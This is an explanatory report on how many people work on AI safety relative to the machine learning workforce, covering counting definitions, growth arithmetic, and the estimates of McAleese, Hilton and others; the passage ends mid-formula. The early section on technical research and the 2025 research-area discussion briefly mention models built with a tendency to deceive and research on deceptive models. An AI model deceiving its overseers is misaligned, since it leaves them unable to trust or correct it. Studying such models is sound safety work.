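# AI safety researchers as a share of the machine learning workforce

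## What is being counted, and when does the ratio improve?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Almost every AI system in wide use today is built with it. AI safety is a much smaller field whose members try to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. The safety share is the number of people who work on AI safety divided by the number who work in machine learning. It is one way to measure whether AI safety is keeping pace with machine learning.

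Both numbers depend on who is counted. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a disaster about as permanent. It excludes the safety of self-driving cars and research on biased algorithms. Including them would make the count of safety researchers considerably larger.

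### The people who work on AI safety

Technical AI safety research is machine learning or conceptual research meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing severe harm. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, places most of it between experiment and theory. Experimenters work directly with current models, and their daily work is mostly programming. Some study why a model produces the output it does (interpretability). Others build models with dangerous traits, such as a tendency to deceive, in order to study them, or design safeguards meant to hold even when the model itself is unsafe (AI control). There are fewer jobs for theorists, who prove theorems and reason about systems that do not exist yet, looking for properties that a safe learning algorithm should have.

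Research leads propose projects and set direction, and contributors, many of them software engineers, carry the projects out. This division of labour affects the count because McAleese uses "researcher" for anyone working on AI safety, including research engineers and research analysts.

Technical safety researchers work at AI companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in university groups such as those at Berkeley and MIT, and at non-profits such as Redwood Research. Some governments now run technical teams too, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers are hardest to count in universities because, as 80,000 Hours points out, academics do a good deal of relevant work on topics like interpretability and inputs designed to fool a model without calling it safety. A count based on the staff pages of safety organisations leaves out these academics.

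AI governance work is research, policy work and advocacy on how societies regulate and oversee AI. 80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* lists at least six branches: government jobs, policy research, work inside AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, third-party auditing, and international coordination. One governance worker might advise a lawmaker on an AI bill, while another writes a company's internal rules for releasing a model. Auditing overlaps with technical work. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for dangerous abilities before their release. Such testing takes technical skill and serves a regulatory purpose, so two careful people could classify the same tester differently. McAleese's "non-technical" column is broader than governance because it also includes work about the field itself,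 such as his own headcount.

Companies also use the phrase "AI governance", mostly for work on complying with the law and controlling their own use of AI. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, draws on a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. About 77% of the organisations surveyed were working on AI governance, and half of the professionals doing this work sat in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. A search for "AI governance" in job titles would count these people together with the few who work on catastrophic risk, and would find far more of the former.

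### Machine learning researchers and everyone else who builds AI

A machine learning researcher is a person who produces new machine learning research. This follows the official definition for science in general in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for research statistics. UNESCO's *Goal 9*, a guide to one of the United Nations' development indicators, repeats the manual's definition of researchers as professionals engaged in "the conception or creation of new knowledge". The manual puts technicians and support staff in separate categories. In practice, people counting machine learning researchers usually rely on publications, a PhD or a research post.

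The AI development workforce is far larger. It consists of the people whose job is to design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy AI systems, and most of them never publish a paper. The group of workers who use AI tools, or whose jobs AI may change, is larger still. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that common ways of counting "AI jobs" combine all these groups.

A firm can sell machine learning services to its clients and employ hardly anyone who does machine learning research. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) used keyword filters and language models to score LinkedIn profiles from 403 consultancies that sell such services and employ about 3.27 million people. Their median estimate was 1,121 people with machine learning research skills, or roughly one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. That interval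 may understate the uncertainty. When checked against human reviewers, the final estimator wrongly passed about 7% of the people who did not qualify. Without correction, that error rate would flag some 240,000 people in a workforce of this size, so the result depends heavily on the statistical model used to correct it. The same method found only 9 researchers among 2,000 employees at Anthropic, a leading AI company, which Schons and colleagues call implausibly low. The exact estimate is therefore unreliable, but its order of magnitude is still informative.

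Some writers narrow the denominator further, to researchers working on capabilities, meaning work that makes AI systems more able rather than safer. In 2022, Benjamin Todd estimated that there were more than 100,000 such researchers. McAleese, looking at the same industry that year, thought the true figure was far lower because he counted only people who push the state of the art forward. If his definition left, hypothetically, 10,000 people, the safety share would be ten times what Todd's estimate implies.

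A safety count like McAleese's includes engineers and analysts, whereas a count of machine learning researchers based on publications includes mostly authors. The ratio of the two therefore includes the safety field's engineers but leaves out most of machine learning's.

### Full-time equivalents, stocks and flows

Many people spend only part of their working time on safety. People who count them deal with this by converting headcounts into full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working time. The Frascati Manual defines it more exactly as the hours a person actually spends on research in a year divided by the hours conventionally worked in that year. Ten professors who each spend a fifth of their time on safety count as ten people but two FTEs.

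Estimates of the number of safety researchers are often in full-time equivalents (FTEs), while counts of machine learning authors or PhD holders are headcounts. Dividing FTEs by a headcount gives a ratio that is too low wherever part-time work on safety is common. The ratio can also rise without anyone new working on safety. If ten professors go from spending one fifth of their time on safety to two fifths, the numerator doubles.

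A stock is the number of people in post at a given moment. A flow is a number of events over a period, such as the PhDs that universities award in a year or the vacancies that employers advertise. Arithmetic ties the two together:

stock next year = stock this year + people who join − people who leave

If a field of 10,000 researchers gains 2,000 people and loses 500 every year, it will have 11,500 researchers after one year and 13,000 after two. It will have grown by 30% even though the number joining each year stayed the same. If that number then fell to 1,000, the field would still grow, because more people would join than leave. So the growth rate of PhDs can't be used as the growth rate of researchers, and dividing the number of safety researchers by the number of PhDs awarded in a year doesn't give their share of the workforce.

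Job postings are also an imperfect count of openings, because employers leave some jobs unadvertised and advertise others that they never mean to fill, as CSET notes. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) reports 331,445 US postings for AI development jobs during 2025 and about 519,000 people in such jobs in March 2026. The number of postings does not show how much the workforce grew, because many postings are to replace someone who left, and some of the people who take the jobs come from other AI jobs.

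### The safety share

Write S for the number of AI safety workers and M for the number of machine learning workers. Then

safety share = S / M

The share rises only if S grows faster than M in percentage terms. If S grows by a fraction g in a year and M by a fraction h, the new share is S(1 + g) / M(1 + h). Dividing by the old share gives the yearly change:

change in share = (1 + g) / (1 + h) − 1

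If the number of safety researchers grows by 20% a year and the machine learning workforce grows by 15%, the safety share rises by 1.20 / 1.15 − 1, or about 4.3% a year. This increase is relative to the current share, so a share of 1% would become 1.043%, not 5.3%. After ten years at these rates, the share would be about half again as large. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives 5%, but this shortcut is only accurate when both rates are small.

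The table shows two invented cases. Both start with 100 safety workers and 10,000 machine learning workers.

| | S | M | Safety share | Gap (M − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10,000 | 1.00% | 9,900 |
| S doubles, M triples | 200 | 30,000 | 0.67% | 29,800 |
| S triples, M doubles | 300 | 20,000 | 1.50% | 19,700 |

If the number of safety researchers (S) doubles while the machine learning workforce (M) triples, the share falls by a third (2 / 3 − 1). People who work in safety will have seen new organisations and fuller conferences, and they will be right that the field grew even though its share fell.

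If S grows from 100 to 300 while M grows from 10,000 to 20,000, the share rises from 1% to 1.5%, but the gap between the groups widens from 9,900 people to 19,700. This is almost unavoidable when S is so much smaller than M, because the gap widens whenever M gains more people than S. In terms of their growth rates, g for S and h for M, that happens when g is less than h × (M / S). At a share of 1%, S would have to grow a hundred times as fast as M in percentage terms to hold the gap steady. If machine learning grew by 10% in a year, safety would have to grow elevenfold. Someone who cites the widening gap and someone who cites the rising share can therefore both be right.

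### Three ways a comparison goes wrong

Changing the definition of an AI worker between years can affect the safety share more than any real growth. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita counted nearly 28 million American AI workers under CSET's older, broader definition and 519,000 under the new one. A safety share that used the old figure one year and the new one the next would rise more than fiftyfold even if nobody changed jobs.

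Small safety counts have the same problem. After McAleese published his estimate, a commenter argued that several organisations on the non-technical list had few or no researchers focused on safety, and cut the total from 93 to about 55. McAleese accepted some of the cuts and now gives 86. Anyone who used 55 for one year and 93 for the next would report growth of nearly 70%, even though the two figures differ only because people disagreed about who belongs on the list.

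Counts made with the same definition and method each year can measure growth accurately even if every total is wrong. Suppose a count misses 40% of safety workers every year. Each total will be too low, but the growth rate will be correct because the same share is missing each time. If later counts find a larger share of the workers, they will overstate growth.

Dividing a worldwide count of safety workers by a national count of machine learning workers overstates the safety share. The two counts are easy to mix because lists of safety organisations usually span countries, while labour statistics usually cover only one. McAleese's list, for example, includes groups in Prague, Oxford and California. If there were 1,000 safety workers worldwide, 600 of them in the United States, and 300,000 machine learning workers worldwide, 100,000 of them in the United States, the world share would be 0.33%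 and the American share 0.6%. Dividing the world's safety workers by America's machine learning workers would give 1%, which is higher than either. This mixed ratio follows the trend in the world share only if the United States keeps the same fraction of the world's machine learning workers, and an analyst would need the worldwide count to check that.

Many safety researchers are also machine learning researchers by any ordinary definition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) measures the share of safety-focused work among 69,290 papers from ten major conferences, and more than three quarters of those papers are in machine learning. If M is a count of the people who wrote such papers, it already includes the safety researchers among them.

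When the share is near 1%, it hardly matters whether M includes the safety researchers, since 100 in 10,000 is 1.00% and 100 to 9,900 is 1.01%. Within a single company, it can matter a good deal. If 20 of a company's 100 researchers work on safety, the ratio is 20% when M includes them and 25% when it doesn't. If ten more researchers move to safety, the first figure rises by half, to 30%, and the second by nearly three quarters, to 43%. Most governance workers, by contrast, are not in M, so adding them to S raises the ratio without changing what machine learning researchers do.

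Double counting can happen inside the numerator too. McAleese at first listed contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for technical safety research, as a separate group. Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, pointed out that four or five of that year's top authors were already counted under their employers. McAleese then looked up the authors one by one and replaced the entry with a list of about 80 people who weren't counted elsewhere in his table.

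## How many people worked on AI safety between 2015 and 2022?

In 2014, almost everyone who worked on AI safety was at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford University, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. The two institutes spent a total of $1.75 million that year. This information comes from AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a guest post that also has some of the few headcounts made at the time.

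By the end of 2016, more than 50 organisations had a programme explicitly about AI safety, but even the largest technical teams were small. MIRI had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents (FTEs), most of whom had only just joined. OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google AI research group, had 0.5 to 1.5 FTEs. The four teams had at most 14 FTEs in total, even if that last figure applies to each company separately. The company figures are based on hearsay about hiring, and these figures leave out people whose work might have helped with AI safety but who didn't describe it that way.

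FHI mostly studied strategy and did little technical work. It grew from 5 staff in 2011 to 16 in 2015, some of them project managers and administrators, according to Wiblin's profile for 80,000 Hours, written in about 2017. He estimated that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working directly on AI safety, but gave no lower bound. The estimate apparently includes strategy researchers as well as technical ones.

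Most other estimates from these years cover only technical researchers. McAleese collected them in 2022 before making his own count. Benjamin Todd put the number at about 30 in 2017, the news site Vox put it at about 50 in 2020, and the estimate in a 2021 talk was fewer than 100. Estimates for 2022 were 100 to 200 in one forum post, about 150 in another, and about 100 from Todd, who multiplied about ten groups by about ten researchers each.

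Todd's figures for 2017 and 2022 imply growth of 27% a year. But five days after McAleese published his count, Todd commented that he had written his 2022 figure of 100 off the top of his head and had missed the latest year of growth. He now preferred 300, though he thought that was more likely to be too high than too low. Using 300 raises the implied growth rate to 58% a year.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible, had about 2,000 "highly engaged" members in 2021, and 450 of them were working on AI safety. That is more than four times the maximum number of technical researchers given in the 2021 talk. Governance work could explain part of the gap, but McAleese found only 86 non-technical workers a year later. The 450 probably include many people who were less closely connected to the field.

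Publications grew faster than any of these headcounts. *Understanding AI Alignment Research*, an analysis that McAleese cites, found fewer than 20 new Alignment Forum posts and preprints in 2017 and more than 400 in 2022. But forum posts grew much faster than preprints, and a post can take far less work than a paper, so the twentyfold rise in output is weak evidence of a similar rise in the number of people.

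### McAleese's count in 2022

McAleese listed the organisations he knew of, estimated the FTEs at each and added them up. He gave most weight to an organisation's own web page listing its researchers, followed by what its staff told him, the number of different authors on its publications, and finally LinkedIn's employee figures. DeepMind labels some of its publications as safety work, so he could count their authors directly. He had to decide for himself which OpenAI publications were about safety.

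McAleese's total for technical researchers was 277. The largest entry, "Other", covers 80 independent researchers, students, and participants in training programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with mentors. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley is next with 25, followed by DeepMind and OpenAI with 20 each, Anthropic with 15 and Redwood Research with 12. The top four entries make up more than half of the total, and he had only medium confidence in each of them. His range for DeepMind was 5 to 60. He was more confident about small groups with a public staff page.

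McAleese's range for the technical total is 99 to 558. He estimated a 95% interval for each organisation, then added up the lower bounds and the upper bounds. The resulting range is too wide to be a 95% interval for the total, unless the errors all point the same way. If he overestimated the number at DeepMind, he may well have underestimated the number at CHAI, and the two errors would partly cancel. For independent errors, the usual approximation is to take the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which gives a range of roughly 200 to 375 for his table.

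However, some of the errors are not independent. A stricter definition of safety research would lower nearly every entry at once. McAleese also thought he had probably missed some organisations, which would make the true figure higher. The narrower range therefore understates the uncertainty too.

He counted 86 people doing non-technical work, with a range of 41 to 203. His count includes ten people each at CSET, the Centre for the Governance of AI, OpenAI and DeepMind, and eight at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. To find people outside the listed organisations, he searched Google Scholar for researchers who gave "AI governance" as an interest. He found about 45, of whom about eight were new to him, and entered ten in his count.

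The two totals add up to 363. McAleese rounded 277 to 300, 86 to 100 and the sum to 400. The rounding adds 37 people, or about a tenth. This is small compared with the other uncertainties, but as large as some differences that people might read as a year's growth.

### How much the corrections changed

McAleese's non-technical total fell only from 93 to 86, but he took 40 people off the list and added 33.

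Fifteen of the 40 had been counted at two existential risk initiatives, at Stanford and Berkeley, that turned out to have no full-time researchers of this kind. Another ten were at GoodAI, a company he moved to the technical table. He also cut his figure for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, from ten to four, and lowered those for three policy and risk institutes that had many affiliates but few researchers working on AI safety. He then added Rethink Priorities, the funder Open Philanthropy and a row for others, and doubled his figures for OpenAI and DeepMind from five to ten each.

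Even people close to the field disagreed about headcounts at small organisations. One commenter, Mauricio, had heard that Epoch had about three FTEs, while another, Zach Stein-Perlman, would have said at least five. Mauricio also had it "on good word" that CSET had well under ten researchers focused on safety. McAleese kept the CSET estimate at ten because the organisation seemed to have a core group of about five, another 20 to 30 researchers around it, and a long list of publications.

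He lowered his count of technical researchers from 30 to 25 at CHAI and from 15 to 10 at MIRI. He used his revised list of Alignment Forum authors for the "Other" row, which counts 80 people.

The "Other" row explains part of the gap between McAleese's 277 and the earlier estimates. If Vox's 50 for 2020 and McAleese's 277 for 2022 were comparable, the field would have more than doubled each year. But a quick estimate based on well-known groups would miss most of the people in "Other", and without them McAleese's total is 197. Some of the growth was real, since 69 of those 197 people worked at organisations that had opened in 2021 or 2022. However, people at new organisations weren't always new to the field. Paul Christiano, for instance, had worked at OpenAI before he went to the Alignment Research Center.

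### Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours

*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated the number at about 400 people, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy.

He counted researchers, engineers and other staff who worked directly on the problem, and only the time they spent on it. He left out people still training for such a job, and engineers whose systems might be useful for safety research but had another main purpose. He also left out work on other harms from AI, even if it might reduce existential risk indirectly. He estimated that there were about 800 more people in supporting roles, but this estimate is very uncertain, with an interval of 2 to 2,357.

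Hilton made the main estimate in three ways. The last row of the table is the geometric mean of the figures above it.

| Method | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Gavin Leech's method, adapted | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's count, adapted | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
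| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. Hilton used it because it suits estimates that could be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, and it gives a single high figure less weight than an ordinary average. An ordinary average of the technical figures would be 348, raised by the 580 from Leech's method, which includes relevant work by academics. The two geometric means add up to 419, which Hilton rounded to 400.

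Hilton's and McAleese's estimates of 400 are not independent, because one of Hilton's three methods is McAleese's count with a few organisations reclassified. Hilton's other two methods give a total of about 460, so the two estimates would still be close without the overlap, but not the same.

*AI Watch* also has problems. Rice records people and organisations associated with the AI safety community without judging whether their work makes AI safer. In June 2024, contributors had not yet sorted 8,139 of the database's 9,061 positions by subject or relation to safety. It listed 363 people at OpenAI, whereas McAleese had estimated that OpenAI had 30 technical and non-technical safety staff in 2022. The database had no end date for 6,172 positions, either because the person still held the job or because nobody had recorded the departure.

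The AI Watch database also missed people and organisations. In late 2022, a commenter on McAleese's post could not find several well-known researchers in it, or organisations such as Conjecture and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anyone using AI Watch therefore has to guess what fraction of each organisation's listed staff works on safety, then allow for missing organisations. Hilton did this and said it took a lot of subjective judgement.

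### Why 300 became 400

Until 19 December 2022, Hilton's profile for 80,000 Hours, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, put the number of AI safety researchers at about 300. Hilton then changed the figure to 400, which he hoped was a better estimate, and wrote that the revision did not reflect a notable change in the number of researchers. He spent about two days on the new estimate, compared with three or four hours on the old one, which relied on AI Watch alone. A footnote to the profile gives the old estimate's 90% interval as around 100 to around 1,500.

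The numbers support his claim. His new figures from AI Watch alone add up to 347, so part of the increase came from going through the same database more carefully and the rest from adding the other two methods. The increase was also entirely in technical researchers, whose implied number rose from 200 (two thirds of 300) to 300 (three quarters of 400), while governance and strategy stayed at 100.

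### Projecting today's staff into the past

McAleese's list of organisations describes a single year. To estimate growth, he combined the list with the organisations' founding years and projected their sizes back to earlier years. These projections depend on an assumption about how organisations grow, and he has used two different ones.

Suppose an organisation started in year f and has N FTEs in a later year T. The model that McAleese used in 2022 assumes that it grew in a straight line from zero:

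FTEs in year t = N × (t − f) / (T − f)

Under this model, an organisation that started in 2015 and has 10 FTEs in 2025 would have had one in 2016 and five in 2020. McAleese later described the model as starting from one person instead of zero, which changes the totals only slightly. His follow-up, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), uses a simpler model in which every organisation has always had its present size, so the same organisation would have had 10 FTEs every year from 2015 on.

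The constant-size model counts each organisation's present staff from the year it opened, so the field grows in the model only when someone starts a new organisation. The model therefore overestimates the field's size in the early years and underestimates its growth rate.

The table applies both models to McAleese's published lists of technical organisations.

| List and model | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
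|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 list, straight line | 22 | 25 | 39 |
| 2022 list, constant size | 45 | 110 | 110 |
| 2025 list, constant size | 56 | 108 | 110 |

The figures in the constant-size rows roughly double in 2016 because the lists add CHAI, OpenAI and several university groups that year at the full size they reached later. For example, the 2025 list gives OpenAI 15 people in 2016, but AI Impacts put the actual number at about one.

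McAleese fitted growth rates of 28% a year with the straight-line model and 21% with the constant-size model. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first covers 2000 to 2022, while the second covers 2010 to 2025 and uses a much longer list. The effect of the model alone is clearer when both models are applied to the 2022 list. Both give 237 people in 2022, but from 2015 to 2022 the straight-line model gives growth of 40% a year and the constant-size model gives 27%.

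A reader of the 2025 analysis noticed that McAleese's estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100, and suggested that he kept discovering people who had been in the field for years. If so, his latest count would probably be too low as well. McAleese replied that he had included more organisations and changed the model. For 2016, the change of model explains the whole increase. Applying the constant-size model to the 2022 list of organisations raises the estimate from 25 to 110, and switching to the longer 2025 list then lowers it slightly, to 108.

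The straight-line model uses the year an organisation began, even if, as with DeepMind, its safety team came years later. It therefore gives DeepMind eight safety researchers in 2016, while the guest post for AI Impacts found three or four. McAleese also points out that the model fits badly when an organisation grows quickly and then levels off. Both models leave out people whose groups do not appear on a later list. AI Impacts reported more than 50 organisations with safety programmes in 2016, but only ten entries on the 2025 list go back that far. Many of the others probably contributed a fraction of one person's time, but together they could add noticeably to a total of 25.

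The 28% has a smaller flaw, which is that the table behind McAleese's growth model still has 50 people for the Alignment Forum and the older, higher figures for CHAI and MIRI, even though he corrected his headcount after readers commented.

### Were there a hundred people in the mid-2010s?

Many say that about 100 people worked on AI safety in the mid-2010s. Estimates of the field's growth depend heavily on whether this is true. If McAleese's figure of 277 technical researchers in 2022 is right, the number grew by 16% a year starting from 100 in 2015, or by 37% a year starting from 30.

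The estimates above for 2015 are all well below a hundred. The constant-size model gives 56. A commenter called Daniel, who remembers the field from that time, would have guessed that at most 30 people were doing what he thought of as research on existential risk from AI. McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high, and gave the example of DeepMind, which has 30 people in his model from 2010 onwards. Daniel was relying on memory, but his number fits the evidence from the time. FHI had 16 staff, not all of them researchers, and MIRI had seven research fellows a year later.

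Only the constant-size model gives a total of about a hundred technical researchers for 2016. Replacing its figures for MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI with the ones in the AI Impacts post cuts that total from 108 to about 65, which still counts CHAI at its 2025 size even though CHAI opened in 2016. A total of a hundred is also inconsistent with Todd's figure of about 30 for 2017 and Vox's figure of about 50 for 2020.

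Spending is a useful check on headcount estimates because budgets are easier to find than staff numbers. AI Impacts estimated that the whole field spent $3.28 million in 2015. That would have left about $33,000 for each of a hundred full-time people, to cover offices, administration and computing as well as salaries. MIRI's 2016 budget was $250,000 per research fellow, and AI Impacts assumed that a researcher at a company cost $300,000. Even at $100,000 a person, well below both figures, the field could have paid for only about 33 people in 2015. Students and volunteers would raise the number somewhat.

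A figure of a hundred is easier to believe if it counts everyone with some involvement, including people who spent a few hours a week on the subject. More than 50 organisations were active in 2016, so two people at each would be enough. A hundred full-time workers of all kinds is also possible by about 2017, when Wiblin put the world's spending on AI safety at $9 million, or $90,000 for each of them. Some people may have taken the number from his "fewer than 100", though he meant it as an upper limit. The number of technical researchers alone reached a hundred later, in 2020 under the straight-line model and in 2022 in Todd's original estimate.

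## How many people work on AI safety in 2025 and 2026?

The usual estimate is that about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs) work on AI safety, about 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. It comes from McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025. Other recent estimates range from a few hundred people to a few thousand, mostly because they use different definitions of AI safety.

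### McAleese's count in September 2025

McAleese used Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and reports its findings, to look for organisations. Ryan Kidd of MATS, the training programme, gave him more data. McAleese then visited the organisations' websites and estimated the FTEs at each from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications, as he had in 2022. He described the final number for each as an intuitive guess. For AI companies such as Google DeepMind, he used their research agendas and papers, and counted teams that work only on technical safety or interpretability.

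His technical list has 70 entries. He marks FHI, MIRI and a research group at New York University as closed in 2024, though MIRI now does mostly advocacy. The largest active entry is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), with 50 FTEs. Next are Anthropic and Apart Research with 40 each, METR (which tests AI models for dangerous abilities) with 31, Google DeepMind with 30, and Goodfire (an interpretability company) with 29. These six account for more than a third of the total. More than half of the active entries have five people or fewer, so a mistake about one large organisation can change the total more than missing several small ones.

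McAleese also assigned each organisation to a research area. Adding up the active entries gives this split:

| Research area | Entries | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 16 | 210 |
| Interpretability | 10 | 122 |
| Evaluations (tests of what models can and will do) | 3 | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 14 | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | 3 | 29 |
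| AI security | 5 | 21 |
| All other areas | 16 | 60 |

Miscellaneous research, language model safety and interpretability have the most organisations, and McAleese names them as the three largest areas. Evaluations have more staff than language model safety, however, although only AISI, METR and Apollo Research are in that group. The split is rough because each organisation can belong to only one area. All 40 people at Anthropic count as interpretability researchers, for example, although the company has also published research on deceptive models and on training models to follow written principles.

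The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The European AI Office is the largest with 50, followed by the Centre for the Governance of AI with 40. AISI appears again, with 25, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge University also has 25. Organisations that McAleese classes as governance have 223 FTEs, research groups have 161 and advocacy groups have 79. The European AI Office, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation together have 85, so government bodies account for about one in six FTEs on the list.

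McAleese also found more than 300 people on Google Scholar who listed "AI governance" as an interest, up from 45 in 2022. The increase suggests that the subject has grown, but people who study corporate compliance or algorithmic bias also use the label.

### Why some people quote 620 and others 604

Two versions of McAleese's analysis are in circulation. One gives 645 technical FTEs, with 620 at active organisations, and the other gives 629, with 604 at active organisations. The version with the higher total lists Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a reader asked about the extra entry, McAleese replied that it was a mistake and that he would remove it.

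Removing one of the two duplicate entries would lower the technical total by either 10 or 40, but the versions differ by 16, so McAleese must have changed other entries as well. The non-technical count also changed, from 45 organisations with 489 FTEs to 49 with 500. The combined total went from 1,109 to 1,104, and both figures round to 1,100.

The longer technical list also has a small arithmetic error, since its rows add up to 649, not 645. None of these differences changes the estimated size of the field much.

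### Errors in both directions

McAleese gave a range for each organisation in 2022, but his 2025 lists give only single figures. If his errors in 2025 were proportionally as large as those he allowed for in 2022, the range for 620 technical FTEs would be about 220 to 1,250. The range would narrow to about 450 to 840 if the errors at different organisations were independent.

Some entries are too high. A member of staff at the Leverhulme Centre objected to its entry of 25 FTEs because they covered a broad mix of AI governance, ethics and humanities research. He thought maybe a quarter of that work was relevant to the governance of advanced AI, and expected similar problems with other broad institutes, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which is listed at 15. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each organisation's staff worked on safety and might have guessed too high. Counting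 only a quarter of the FTEs at both institutes would cut the non-technical total by 30. In 2022, a commenter had already objected to an entry of ten for the Leverhulme Centre.

McAleese's technical list also includes organisations that mainly support researchers. 80,000 Hours' guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* describes Constellation and the London Initiative for AI Safety as coworking and event spaces, and MATS as a provider of fellowships. McAleese counts 48 FTEs across the three. Some of these people may well do research. But if the 18 at Constellation include researchers who use its offices while working for another organisation on the list, he has counted them twice.

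The omissions are probably larger. One reader, who works on technical safety at a university, said that McAleese had really estimated the number of people at AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a researcher who splits their time between ordinary tests of language models and new methods for alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend). His count would miss such a researcher. The reader replied that it also misses people who work on safety more or less full-time but don't use the label or belong to a safety organisation.

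The same reader suggested checking Chinese research institutes and the "Responsible AI" programmes at American universities. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, is the only recognisably Chinese entry on the technical list. The non-technical list has a few more, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance with 5 FTEs and Concordia AI with 8. Adding the Responsible AI programmes would be more contentious, because many of them study harms such as discrimination that McAleese leaves out.

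Independent researchers are mostly missing as well. The 2025 list has no equivalent of the 80-person "Other" row from 2022, although it has entries for MATS and two named individuals. McAleese said he might add an "other" category. Readers also thought he had undercounted the safety teams inside AI companies. The count dates from September 2025, so it leaves out any organisation that has opened since.

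The reader who noticed that McAleese had raised his figures for past years suggested that the true number today might be 50% to 100% higher. McAleese attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and a new growth model. The new model alone can explain the rise in the 2016 figure, so the case for a large undercount has to depend on the people his method misses.

### Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute

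AISI publishes its own staff figure, which makes it a useful check on McAleese's guesses. Its website reports more than 100 technical staff, more than double McAleese's 50. In other, apparently older text on the site, AISI describes recruiting "over 30 technical staff" and growing quickly. McAleese's figure lies between the two, so it could have been right at some point but is now out of date.

The institute's number is an imperfect substitute for his because "technical staff" may include engineers who keep computer systems running, although he does count research engineers elsewhere. AISI gives no figure for its policy, operations and strategy teams, so his 25 non-technical FTEs are harder to check. Replacing his 50 with 100 would raise the technical total by 8%.

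Governments also pay for safety research outside their own institutes. In February 2026, AISI announced the first grants from its Alignment Project, which is funding 60 projects and has £27 million in total. If each project had two researchers, that would be 120 people. Some probably work for organisations on McAleese's list, but a list of safety organisations wouldn't count professors who take a grant and stay in an ordinary computer science department.

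### How many people work directly on alignment?

Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) give a much narrower count in *PSA*, a short post from that June. They had talked to someone who assumed that much of the field was working out how to align superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but they knew of very few people who were. Their list, which ends with two question marks, consists of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), probably a newly announced group called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and scattered people at universities or working alone.

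Nguyen and Barnett give no headcount. McAleese counts four full-time equivalents at ARC and eight at the active groups working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals. Even including Sequent, the DeepMind researchers and the people working alone, the total may be in the dozens. By this standard, most of McAleese's 600 do indirect work: they measure what models can do, assess risks, design controls or study how models go wrong. Nguyen and Barnett don't say whether this is good or bad, and neither works on alignment.

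Paul Christiano, whose research ideas ARC is pursuing, replied that "a few hundred people" do what he would call direct alignment work. He included research on supervising models whose work humans struggle to check, on how models generalise from their training, and on interpretability. McAleese's list supports a number of this size. Its theorists and its researchers in interpretability, language model safety and reinforcement learning safety total about 245 FTEs, and some of the 210 in the miscellaneous group would qualify too.

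They disagree about whether lessons from today's models will carry over to superintelligent ones. Another commenter gave two likely reasons for doubt: methods that work on current systems may tell us little about much stronger ones, and researchers who want results now will be drawn to methods that work only because the model is weak. Christiano expects many of the techniques to remain important. He also described a common plan to align systems slightly more capable than humans and improve the methods as the systems improve. Someone making today's models more honest is working on the alignment of superintelligent AI if that plan works, but may have contributed very little to it if the plan fails.

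Other commenters thought that Nguyen and Barnett had applied their standard unevenly. The list includes some of DeepMind's work on debate, a technique in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a human can judge which is right. One commenter argued that debate will clearly not keep working at every level of capability, so it belongs on the list no more than a lot of other work on current models does. Nguyen and Barnett say they aren't confident about where to draw the line.

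Several people named groups that the post had missed, including Softmax, Geodesic and Owain Evans's group, Truthful AI. McAleese gives these three a total of ten FTEs. Adding them barely changes the overall count, but including everyone who tries to align current models adds hundreds of people.

### Does academic AI research count?

In 2020, Gavin Leech argued that the AI safety field was leaving out a great deal of useful work by academics with no connection to it. For example, making a model robust to noise in its input is a safety problem and also a condition for selling the product. Leech thought some of this work would help people control much more advanced AI, whatever the researchers' reasons for doing it.

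He began with the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at 84,000 to 103,000. He then estimated what share of their work was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

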